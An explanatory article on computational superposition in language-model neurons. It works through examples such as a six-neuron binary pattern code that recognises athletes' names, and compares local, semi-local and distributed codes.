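# Computational superposition in language model neurons: how groups of neurons identify one feature by a shared binary-style code

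## Neurons, features and two kinds of superposition

Computational superposition is a way for a neural network to compute more things than it has neurons. The network spreads each computation over a group of neurons, and the groups overlap. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal activity, which algorithms it runs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which set off most of the research on the subject, notes that neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for one recognisable thing. This makes the work of interpreting them much harder.

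### Inside an MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back into it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, which is how the vector at "security" comes to hold the fact that the previous word was "social". MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) then process each token's vector separately, in two steps:

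h = ReLU(Wx + b)

y = Vh

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one token. Each row of W holds the input weights of one neuron, so Wx is a list of weighted sums, one per neuron. The vector b adds a constant, the neuron's bias, to each sum. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron with a negative bias has a positive activation only when its weighted sum is larger than the size of the bias. (Many language models use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.) The entries of h are the neurons' activations, and a neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero. Each column of V is one neuron's output vector, and y is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

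Without the ReLU, the two steps would collapse into one linear map. The ReLU also makes neurons a sensible unit of analysis. It acts on each entry of h separately, so rotating h before applying it would give a different network. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that h has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights of every layer that touches it, and get the same behaviour. The word "neuron" is therefore used only for the MLP layers.

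### Features, readouts and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this is the phrase *social security*". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, and Elhage and colleagues offer three working ones without committing to any. Theorists usually simplify the idea. For example, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, treat a feature as a function that equals 1 on inputs with the property and 0 on all others. They also assume that each feature, when present, contributes a fixed list of activations, called its direction, and that the contributions of several features add up.

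A neuron is polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated features. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of dice and on pictures of poets. An observer who sees such a neuron fire can't tell from that alone which feature is present, and has to check other neurons as well.

Suppose the phrase "social security" (feature A) raises neurons 1 and 2 by 1, and "blood pressure" (feature B) raises neurons 1 and 3 by 1. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both features. Averaging neurons 1 and 2 gives a way to detect A. A set of weights used to detect a feature like this is called a readout.

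| Present | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Readout for A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 |

The unwanted 0.5 in the readout for A is interference from B, which comes through the neuron they share. In general, if r is the readout for feature i and u₁, u₂, … are the feature directions, the readout returns the signal, (r·uᵢ)fᵢ, plus the interference, which is the sum of (r·uⱼ)fⱼ over all other features present.

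In this small example, a better readout is half of (neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3), which is exactly 1 when A is present and exactly 0 when it is absent, whether or not B is present. This works because there are three neurons for only two features. Once independent features outnumber neurons, linear readouts can't cancel all the interference between them, only keep it small. Hänni and colleagues therefore require a readout to be within some ε of the feature's true value on every allowed input.

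Interference stays small when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present in any one input. Nanda gives the example of two features that each occur 1% of the time, independently. A code that fails only when both are present is useful about 2% of the time and wrong 0.01% of the time. Mutually exclusive features suit such a code even better. "Social security" and "blood pressure" cannot both end at the same token, so the last row of the table never occurs. A chapter heading in The Inside View's podcast interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* uses the phrase "prime real estate for superposition" for this kind of exclusion.

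### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Representational superposition means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example stores two features, each 0 or 1, in the single number f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how well this works in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. A decoder that applies one ReLU to the number and another to its negative recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, however rare the features are, so most of the benefit depends on the decoder being nonlinear.

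Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn codes of this kind in training, without having them built in. Their network compressed a vector f of artificial features into a shorter vector Ef and then reconstructed it approximately as ReLU(EᵀEf + c), where E is a learned matrix and c a learned bias. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained a linear network, which was the same but without the ReLU. With 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, the linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important, and at first in opposed pairs like the one above.

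With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the learned directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature is present at strength 1, the readouts along the two neighbouring directions are about 0.31 and those along the two far directions about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a negative bias reduces the positive ones. The bias also reduces the true signal, so the trained network lengthens its directions to compensate. The linear network cannot remove either kind of error, and Elhage and colleagues explain that the harm from interference there is always at least as large as the benefit of storing an extra feature.

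The experiment shows that superposition, previously a hypothesis, happens in at least some trained networks. But its features were synthetic, and the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real models. The experiment also covers only how features are stored. The network's only task is to reproduce its input, and the short vector in the middle has no activation function, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

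### Computing more features than there are neurons

Computing is a different demand. Suppose the residual stream at some token already holds two features: x₁ is 1 if the current word is "security" and x₂ is 1 if the previous word is "social". The phrase is their AND, and until some layer produces it, it does not exist as a feature in its own right. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant equals the AND. Such a sum would have to be 0 when neither word is present and 0 when either is present alone, which forces it to be 0 when both are. One neuron is enough, however, as Hänni and colleagues note:

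ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 possible words form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to give each pair its own neuron.

Alternatively, several ANDs can share a neuron. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) fires when at least two of its three words are present, so it helps compute three different ANDs, but other neurons with different sets of words are needed to identify which pair is present. Hänni and colleagues prove that neurons shared in this way can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided few words are present at once.

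Interference is harder to reason about in computation than in storage. Adding the third word to the shared neuron raises its activation by 1 if at least one of the other two is present, and otherwise changes nothing. The interference a feature causes therefore depends on which other features are present, whereas in linear storage it is always the same. Nanda calls the storage case "bottleneck" superposition and the computation case "neuron" superposition. He expects neuron superposition to be messier for this reason, but considers it an open question whether it is harder for models to handle in practice. Elhage and colleagues found neuron superposition in a small network trained to output absolute values. Theoretical bounds suggest that, for broad families of tasks, computing features takes many more neurons than storing them.

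Researchers use the term computational superposition in different ways. The strict definition compares the number of functions with the number of neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) examine whether a network can implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities when its inputs are sparse. By that standard, a layer of 50 neurons that computes 50 functions does not qualify, no matter how much the functions share neurons. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term for many decisions that all read one vector holding more features than dimensions. Each decision has its own output unit, so functions never outnumber units, and the limited resource is the number of dimensions in the stored vector. A looser usage covers any feature that a group of shared neurons computes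 together, whether or not anyone has compared the number of functions with the number of neurons.

From here on, "computational superposition" has the strict meaning. The loose usage still describes something real, which needs its own name. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, call the set of neurons that fire for a feature its codeword. In the table above, the codeword of "social security" is 110 and that of "blood pressure" is 101, where 1 means the neuron fires. A pattern code is a scheme in which the codeword identifies the feature but no single neuron does. If we add a third phrase with codeword 011, every neuron fires for two phrases, so it takes a pair of neurons to identify one. This is a pattern code but not superposition in the strict sense, because there are only as many features as neurons.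 The distinction matters in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. One can show that a particular phrase has a codeword without knowing whether the layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

### Why polysemantic neurons are not proof

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. However, a neuron that fires for unrelated things doesn't prove that its layer is in superposition. The standard counterexample is a rotation, where the layer has no more features than neurons, but the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons.

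Suppose two neurons have biases that hold them at an activation of 1 when no feature is present. Feature A raises both by 0.5, while feature B lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. Both neurons respond to both features, so each would look polysemantic if inspected alone. But the feature directions, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), are at right angles. In all four combinations of the features being present or absent, the sum of the two neurons' departures from 1 is exactly A, and the second departure minus the first is exactly B. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference or crowding, along axes turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system, while overlap between feature directions is not, since a rotation leaves it unchanged.

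Neurons may also be mixed because of the computation itself. ReLU neurons can approximate the product of two numbers x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The neurons that approximate the first square respond to large x and to large y, even though the problem again has only two dimensions.

Neurons can also look polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Shi and colleagues report polysemantic units in models with spare capacity, where features are under no pressure to share neurons. They also cite a problem with the usual way of inspecting a neuron, which is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that random directions in a network's activation space gave coherent-looking sets of top inputs about as often as trained neurons did. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained model comes from superposition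 and how much from these other causes.

A stronger case for superposition has to be about the directions that represent features. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires these directions to overlap and a single decoder to still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Superposition in the full sense also requires more such features than dimensions. Experimenters can check all of this in a toy network because they put the features there, but in a language model they have to estimate the directions, so the check is only as reliable as those estimates.

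## One neuron, a weighted sum, or a pattern: three ways to recognise a name

Suppose a network receives a first name and a last name and has to decide whether together they name a known athlete. It should accept "Peyton Manning" and reject "Peyton Ruth". The task is small enough to solve by hand, which makes it easy to see how a pattern code differs from simpler schemes.

The eight athletes are Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning, Lionel Messi, Roger Federer, Usain Bolt, Tim Duncan and Michael Jordan. The input has 16 entries, one for each first name and one for each last name. Exactly one first-name entry and one last-name entry equal 1, and the rest are 0, a format called one-hot encoding. In the formulas below, "Peyton" means the value of the entry for Peyton. Of the 64 possible inputs, 8 are valid.

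Neither the first name nor the last name alone can show whether a pair is valid, because each name occurs in one valid pair and seven invalid ones. A similar problem arises in language models whenever a name takes up more than one token. In a study of how a language model recalls which sports athletes play, Google DeepMind points out that sharing a first name doesn't make Michael Jordan and Michael Smith more likely to play the same sport.

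### One neuron per person

The most direct solution gives every athlete a neuron. Michael Jordan's neuron computes

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

This is the same AND as in the "social security" example, so it is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for every other name. The other seven neurons work the same way, and the eight activations sum to 1 for a valid name and 0 for an invalid one.

This scheme has no interference because each neuron fires for only one person. It also makes it easy to attach facts to a person. If Michael Jordan's neuron has an output vector that points towards "basketball", later layers receive that fact whenever the neuron fires.

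The same trick works fairly well with GELU, which Google DeepMind treats as a "soft ReLU". The sum inside the neuron is 1 when both names are present, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is. GELU turns these into about 0.84, 0 and −0.16. If the network multiplies the input weights and bias by 4 and divides the output by 4, the three values become almost exactly 1, 0 and 0.

The drawback is the cost. Eight athletes take eight neurons and a thousand athletes take a thousand, so there is no superposition at all.

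### Why a plain weighted sum fails

A plain weighted sum gives each first name a number and each last name a number, adds the two, and accepts the pair if the total exceeds a cut-off t:

f(first, last) = a(first) + b(last) + c

A linear probe that reads directly from the name tokens computes a weighted sum and compares it with a cut-off. This works for a single athlete. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each count 1 and every other name counts 0, a cut-off of 1.5 accepts Michael Jordan and nobody else. The sum only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off, so the probe works even though no weighted sum equals the AND of two words.

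The trouble starts with a second athlete. Write out the scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and add them:

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = a(Michael) + b(Jordan) + a(Tim) + b(Duncan) + 2c

Now swap the surnames. The same four numbers appear in a different order, so

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If a weighted sum accepts both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, each scores above the cut-off t, so their scores add up to more than 2t. The scores for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same total, because they combine the same first names and surnames. At least one of them must therefore also score above t and be accepted, even though neither is one of the real athletes.

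The proof makes no assumption about the weights, so it holds however they are trained. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Passing f through a sigmoid, or any other function that always increases, only moves the cut-off. The valid and invalid pairs are not linearly separable.

The same argument applies to each of the 28 pairs that eight athletes form. Each pair has its own two swapped names, and at least one of them is accepted, so a plain sum that accepts all eight valid names also accepts at least 28 of the 56 invalid ones. A sum reaches this minimum if the athletes are numbered from 1 to 8, each first name adds its athlete's number, and each last name subtracts its athlete's number. Valid names then total 0, so a cut-off just below 0 accepts them all, plus the 28 invalid names in which the first name has the higher number.

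Google DeepMind turned the identity into a measurement, the "non-linear excess", and used it on neurons in a real language model. To find the excess of a neuron for Michael Jordan, take its average activation in four cases and combine them:

excess = (both names) − (only Jordan) − (only Michael) + (neither name)

"Only Jordan" means Jordan with some other first name, such as Keith Jordan. If the neuron's activation is a sum of contributions from the two names, the excess is 0. An AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

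### A pattern code with six neurons

With fewer neurons than athletes, some neurons have to serve several people. The proof also limits what one of these shared neurons can do, because a ReLU neuron fires when a weighted sum passes a cut-off. A neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must therefore fire for at least one of the swapped names. For example,

ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1)

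fires for all four combinations. Google DeepMind describes such a neuron as computing (Michael OR Tim) AND (Duncan OR Jordan). What the task calls for is (Michael AND Jordan) OR (Tim AND Duncan), and no single ReLU neuron can fire for exactly those inputs.

Several shared neurons can together identify an athlete if each covers a different group of athletes, so that their errors are not all the same. In the network below, each neuron covers four athletes, and three neurons cover each athlete. A 1 means the neuron covers the athlete.

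| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peyton Manning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lionel Messi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Roger Federer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Usain Bolt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

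Each row is an athlete's codeword. Every neuron has an input weight of 1 from the first and last names of the athletes it covers, a weight of 0 from all other names, and a bias of −1. Neuron 1, for instance, computes

ReLU(Babe + Serena + Peyton + Lionel + Ruth + Williams + Manning + Messi − 1)

The neuron has an activation of 1 if the first name and the last name both come from its group, and 0 otherwise. It is a poor detector of real athletes because it fires for 16 combinations of names, only four of which are valid.

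The output adds up the six activations and subtracts 2.5. If the result is positive, the name is valid.

| Input | Neurons covering the first name | Neurons covering the last name | Neurons that fire | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |
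| Michael Duncan | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Tim Jordan | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

For "Peyton Ruth", neurons 1 and 3 receive both names and compute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Neuron 5 receives only "Peyton" and neuron 2 only "Ruth", so each computes 1 − 1 = 0. Neurons 4 and 6 receive neither name, and the ReLU turns their −1 into 0. Only neurons 1 and 3 fire, which is one neuron too few.

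The last two rows are the swapped names, on which the plain sum failed. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan each score 0.5, for a total of 1, while the swapped names total −1. Under the plain sum, these two totals had to be equal.

### Why counting the neurons works

Neurons 1 to 3 encode a three-bit binary number for each athlete, from 111 for Babe Ruth to 000 for Michael Jordan. Neurons 4 to 6 hold the complement, so neuron 4 has a 1 wherever neuron 1 has a 0, and neurons 5 and 6 do the same for neurons 2 and 3 respectively.

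Take neurons 1 and 4, which together deal with the first bit. If both names have a 1 there, neuron 1 fires. If both have a 0, neuron 4 fires. If the names differ, each neuron receives only one name and neither fires. For bits p and q, the two activations add up to

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is 1 when p and q are equal and 0 when they differ. The number of neurons that fire is therefore the number of bits on which the two names agree. Different athletes differ in at least one bit, so the count reaches three only when both names belong to the same athlete.

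The complement neurons are needed because a neuron of this kind can only detect that both names have a 1. With only neurons 1 to 3, none would fire for "Michael Jordan".

For any first name, one surname agrees with it on all three bits, three surnames agree on two bits, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. Over all 64 inputs, this gives 8 scores of 0.5, 24 of −0.5, 24 of −1.5 and 8 of −2.5. The network rejects "Babe Jordan" by a wide margin and "Peyton Ruth" by a narrow one, though both are equally wrong. With GELU in place of ReLU, each bit on which the names agree contributes about 0.68 instead of 1 (0.84 from one neuron and −0.16 from its complement), and a cut-off of about 1.7 separates the correct names from the rest.

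The design extends easily to more people. With m bits one can number 2ᵐ people, and each bit takes two neurons, so n people need 2 log₂(n) neurons, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. The cut-off is the number of bits minus one half.

| People | Neurons, one per person | Neurons, pattern code | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 64 | 12 | 5.5 |
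| 1,024 | 1,024 | 20 | 9.5 |

Six neurons with the same cut-off could recognise 20 athletes instead of eight, because there are 20 ways to choose three neurons out of six. The counting argument only requires that every athlete has the same number of neurons and that no two athletes have the same set. Two different sets of three neurons can share at most two, so a mismatched name never reaches three.

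These small numbers depend on every input containing exactly one first name and one last name. Shi and colleagues note that the width of shared-neuron constructions for computing ANDs varies with how the inputs are encoded and how sparse they are. Suppose "Peyton", "Lionel" and "Jordan" were all present. Neurons 1 and 6 would each receive two names and have an activation of 1, while neuron 5 would receive all three and have an activation of 2. The total of 4 is above the 2.5 cut-off, so the network would accept a combination that contains no valid name. With one neuron per person, no neuron would fire. The network also detects only whether a name is valid, and a single weighted sum with a cut-off can't pick out every possible subset of the eight athletes from these neurons.

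Sharing also makes individual neurons harder to judge by their non-linear excess. For "Peyton Manning", a neuron that fires only for him has an excess of 1. Neuron 1 covers him and three of the seven other athletes, so its excess is 1 − 3/7 − 3/7 + 9/49, or about 0.33. Neuron 2 doesn't cover him, but it fires for 16 of the 49 names that contain neither "Peyton" nor "Manning", so its excess is 0 − 0 − 0 + 16/49, also about 0.33. A positive excess therefore shows that a neuron combines names nonlinearly, but not that it helps to identify a particular person. The problem is severe here because each neuron covers half of all the names. For a neuron that fires for almost no names, the last term would be close to zero.

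### Is a pattern only a weighted sum?

One might object that the network's last step adds up six numbers and compares the total with a cut-off, which is just what the plain sum did. As a description of the last step, this is correct. A weighted sum with a cut-off can in fact detect any pattern of firing neurons. Take a codeword with k ones, add the activations of the neurons that should fire, and subtract those of the neurons that should not. When every activation is 0 or 1, this gives

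score = k − (number of mismatches)

A perfect match scores k. Each neuron that fires when it shouldn't, or doesn't fire when it should, lowers the score by 1. Every other pattern therefore scores k − 1 or less, so a cut-off at k − 1/2 accepts only the codeword.

Peyton Manning's codeword is 101010, so his score is neurons 1 + 3 + 5 minus neurons 2 + 4 + 6, with a cut-off of 2.5:

| Input | Neurons 1 to 6 | Mismatches | Score for Peyton Manning |
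|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101010 | 0 | 3 |
| Peyton Ruth | 101000 | 1 | 2 |
| Babe Ruth | 111000 | 2 | 1 |
| Michael Jordan | 000111 | 4 | −1 |

Subtraction matters when one codeword contains another. If one feature had the codeword 110 and another 111, a score that only added the first two neurons would be equally high for both. The athlete network doesn't need subtraction, because every codeword has three ones and no input makes more than three neurons fire.

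So a pattern code is a plain sum with a nonlinear step inside each neuron before the sum and a cut-off after it. It doesn't need a special operation to recognise the pattern as a whole. It's easy to check what each step contributes.

Without the ReLUs, each neuron outputs its weighted sum minus 1. Each first name and each last name has three neurons, so the six outputs add up to 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 for all 64 inputs, and the network can no longer distinguish any name from any other. No change to the output weights would fix this, because everything before the cut-off is now linear and the proof about swapped surnames applies.

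If we keep the ReLUs but remove the cut-off, the output is the number of neurons that fire. "Peyton Ruth" gets 2 and "Peyton Manning" gets 3, so the output measures resemblance to a valid name. This is enough for some purposes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied a trained network that gives each of 100 features a binary codeword over 50 neurons, and found that it reads the features out with a linear map. A linear readout can keep interference small, but an exact yes or no requires a cut-off.

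In a transformer, a neuron in a later layer could apply the threshold by computing ReLU(total − 2), where the total is the number of firing neurons. The result is 1 for a valid name and 0 for all the others. But this adds a nonlinearity, and a network that needed a separate detector for each of the eight athletes would need eight of them. To measure how much the six neurons compute by themselves, we have to count these later steps separately.

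The matching score also works only if each neuron is either off or on at a fixed strength. If neuron 1 had an activation of 2 on "Peyton Ruth", the total would be 3 and the network would accept the name. A possible remedy is to identify a feature by the neurons that stay off. A ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly 0, so the readout can give those neurons negative weights and check that the total is exactly 0. This works even when activation strengths vary, provided that no other feature leaves the same set of neurons off.

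One can write a matching score for any pattern, so detecting a feature this way is weak evidence about what the network does with it. Shi and colleagues note more generally that decoding a feature doesn't establish that later parts of the network use it.

### What training produced instead

The researchers who built the counting design by hand also trained a network on eight athletes' names to see whether it would arrive at the same solution. They gave it six neurons, enough for the counting design but, they thought, not for much else. After training, a couple of neurons raised the score of valid names, as in the counting design. The others formed pairs that lowered the score of invalid names by a method the researchers hadn't expected.

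Each first name in this method has an arbitrary number, and the matching last name has the same number with the opposite sign. Using the numbering from 1 to 8 again, "Babe" is +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" is +3 and "Manning" −3. Call the sum of the two numbers s. The two neurons compute

ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s)

For a valid name, the numbers cancel, so s is 0 and neither neuron fires. For "Peyton Ruth", s is 3 − 1 = 2, so the first neuron fires. For "Babe Manning", s is 1 − 3 = −2, so the second neuron fires. The two activations add up to the absolute value of s, so a readout that subtracts their sum from 0.5 is positive only for valid names.

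With these same weights, the plain sum wrongly accepted 28 names because its cut-off could exclude only names on one side of zero. Two neurons in effect provide a cut-off on each side. The sum still obeys the identity, because swapping the surnames of Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning gives +2 and −2, which add up to 0, just as the two valid names do.

Two such neurons can store any number of names on their own, provided no first or last name belongs to more than one athlete. The researchers showed this by building that network too. Suppose the list included Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson. "Jordan" and "Johnson" would both have to cancel "Michael", so they would have the same number. "Magic" would have to cancel "Johnson", so it would also cancel "Jordan", and the network would accept "Magic Jordan".

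Training could find this solution with only two neurons. The neurons were LeakyReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. Networks that started with negative scores reached the solution reliably. Others needed help to avoid getting stuck, for example from an aggressive learning-rate schedule or the randomness of small-batch training. When the researchers added random noise of about 10% to every weight and bias, accuracy fell, but further training restored it completely. Recovery was harder with more noise.

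Some sensitivity to error is expected. If the numbers run from 1 to 8, a 10% error in the largest is 0.8, more than the 0.5 that separates a valid name from rejection. For 64 people, keeping the numbers a whole unit apart would require a range of about 64 units, while the counting network's input weights are 0 or 1 however many people it covers.

For a yes-or-no answer, the cancelling pair needs fewer neurons than the pattern code, two rather than six for eight athletes and two rather than twelve for 64. The small size of a pattern code is therefore no reason to assume that a trained network uses one. The network in this case had room for a pattern code, but after training most of the neurons did something else.

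What the cancelling pair can't provide is the person's identity, as the activations that each method leaves behind make plain:

| Input | One neuron per person | Pattern code | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 10000000 | 111000 | 0, 0 |
| Lionel Messi | 00010000 | 100011 | 0, 0 |
| Peyton Ruth | 00000000 | 101000 | 2, 0 |

The two neurons in the cancelling pair have the same activations for Babe Ruth and Lionel Messi, so no set of output weights on them could send "baseball" to later layers for one athlete and "soccer" for the other. In a transformer, the first and last names would still be in the residual stream, but a later layer would have to combine them again. The pattern code activates a different set of neurons for each athlete, which later layers can use to look up facts about the person.

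For this reason, the researchers suspect that networks use the counting method alone when they must identify a person as well as check that the name is valid, but their experiments didn't test this. Google DeepMind tested a related idea, involving shared neurons that each respond to several athletes' names, in a real language model. The results contradicted the simplest version of that idea.

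## The comparison with binary numbers, and where it breaks down

The athlete network gave each person a binary number, a kind of code that lets a few neurons identify many things. A neuron that is either on or off has two states, so two neurons have four joint states, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. Four neurons can therefore identify sixteen items, and 50 neurons have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ patterns.

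The count is correct, but it is only the number of distinct patterns. A language model layer also has to represent several features at once, in a form that later layers can read.

### Four ways to code a coloured shape

The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the options in 1989 with four codes for coloured shapes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, goes through them again to work out how superposition relates to older ideas about neural codes. With four colours and four shapes there are sixteen items, and the neurons are all on-off:

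| Code | Neurons | One neuron responds to | A green square activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one colour-shape pair | the green-square neuron |
| Semi-local | 8 | one colour or one shape | the green neuron and the square neuron |
| Semi-distributed | fewer than 8 | several colours or several shapes | A and B for green, D and E for square |
| Highly distributed | 4 | half of the sixteen pairs | its own four-bit pattern |

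The local code uses one computing element for each entity. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, describe this as the most straightforward scheme. Olah points out that it is very flexible, though it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together by having the neuron for each fire. A later neuron could also fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

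The semi-local code loses both abilities. A red circle and a blue square together activate the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a blue circle and a red square. No weighted sum with a cut-off can pick out only black circles and white triangles, for the same reason that no such sum could recognise two athletes without accepting a name with the surnames swapped. But the semi-local code helps with generalisation, because a later layer that learns something about green things can apply it to every green shape. In a local code, it would have to learn about each pair separately.

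The codes further down the table use fewer neurons. Olah argues that two different strategies reduce the number, so the four codes do not belong on a single scale from local to distributed. In composition, independent features such as "green" and "square" each have their own representation, and an object activates several of them together. In superposition, features share neurons, so there can be more features than neurons. The semi-local code uses only composition, and the highly distributed code uses only superposition. The semi-distributed code uses both. Its colours share one group of neurons and its shapes share another, but colours and shapes still combine freely.

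The two strategies compete because both use up patterns. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations and each needs its own pattern, so n can't be larger than m. If only one feature occurs at a time, each feature needs one pattern and the layer can represent 2ᵐ features. This is why the highly distributed code treats the sixteen pairs as its features. Eight colours and shapes that could occur in any combination would need 256 patterns, and four neurons have only sixteen.

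In most cases of interest, several features can be present at once, but not in every combination. Suppose there are 1,000 features and at most five are present at once. That allows about 8.3 trillion combinations, and 43 on-off neurons have enough patterns to give each one its own. If all combinations could occur, it would take 1,000 neurons. Olah describes the combinations that rarely or never occur as "holes" in which a network can store other features. He notes that if the number of features present at once is fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. He takes this from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero list of numbers from a few measurements.

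### Two numbers in the same place

We get the figure of 43 neurons by assuming that every combination of features has its own pattern, chosen in advance. In a layer of neurons, each feature instead has one codeword, and when several features are present, their codewords are superimposed.

Binary numbers can't reliably identify two items that are present at once. Suppose items 5 (0101) and 3 (0011) are both present. If each neuron fires when either item's code has a 1 in its position, the result is 0111, which is the code for 7. Adding the activations doesn't solve the problem, because the result, 0112, is also the sum of 7 (0111) and 1 (0001).

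Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, an encyclopedia article about codes in the brain, describe a general limit of dense codes, in which about half the neurons fire for each item. Such a code can represent only one pattern at a time, because superimposing more makes it ambiguous. Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* compares how many items each type of code can represent at once, listing unlimited for local codes, several for sparse codes and one for dense codes.

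One could give each feature present its own block of neurons, as a computer gives each number its own place in memory. Five blocks of ten neurons would hold any five of 1,000 features. But something would then have to assign each feature to a block, and "social security" would activate different neurons depending on what else was present, so it would no longer have a codeword.

### Reading "red" from a dense code

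Later layers also have to read individual properties. Olah notes that a linear probe can't pick out most colours or shapes from the highly distributed code. With four neurons, "red" covers four of the sixteen patterns. A linear probe applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the neurons' values, and it can separate only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four patterns from the remaining twelve. In 24 of these sets, two neurons have fixed values and the other two vary freely. The other 64 each consist of one pattern plus three of the four patterns that differ from it in a single neuron. If the patterns were assigned to the items at random, a linear probe could detect "red" perfectly only about 5% of the time.

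A more careful assignment, in which the first two neurons encode the colour and the last two encode the shape, lets a probe detect each colour on its own. However, if red is 11 and blue is 00, no weighted sum with a cut-off can detect "red or blue", because it would have to accept 00 and 11 while rejecting 01 and 10.

Olah also gives an example of the opposite mistake. In the local code, a probe can easily detect red by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circle, red square and so on. He doesn't think this code should be understood as having a "red" feature, since each neuron stands for a pair of a color and a shape.

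### One wrong neuron

When every pattern is in use, changing any one neuron produces another valid pattern. If the last neuron fires by mistake, 6 (0110) becomes 7 (0111), and nothing about the new pattern shows that it is wrong. If each neuron in a 50-neuron binary number is independently wrong 1% of the time, the whole number is right only about 60% of the time.

This problem arises because the code uses every pattern, not because it is dense. Sixteen random patterns over 50 neurons would differ from each other in about 25 neurons on average, so a few errors would do no harm. Földiák rates the fault tolerance of dense codes as very high. Földiák and Endres explain that a brain has so many neurons that most of a dense code's capacity would be redundant, and that redundancy protects against failures. Spare patterns don't help when many features are active at once, though, because superimposing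 many dense codewords makes nearly every neuron fire.

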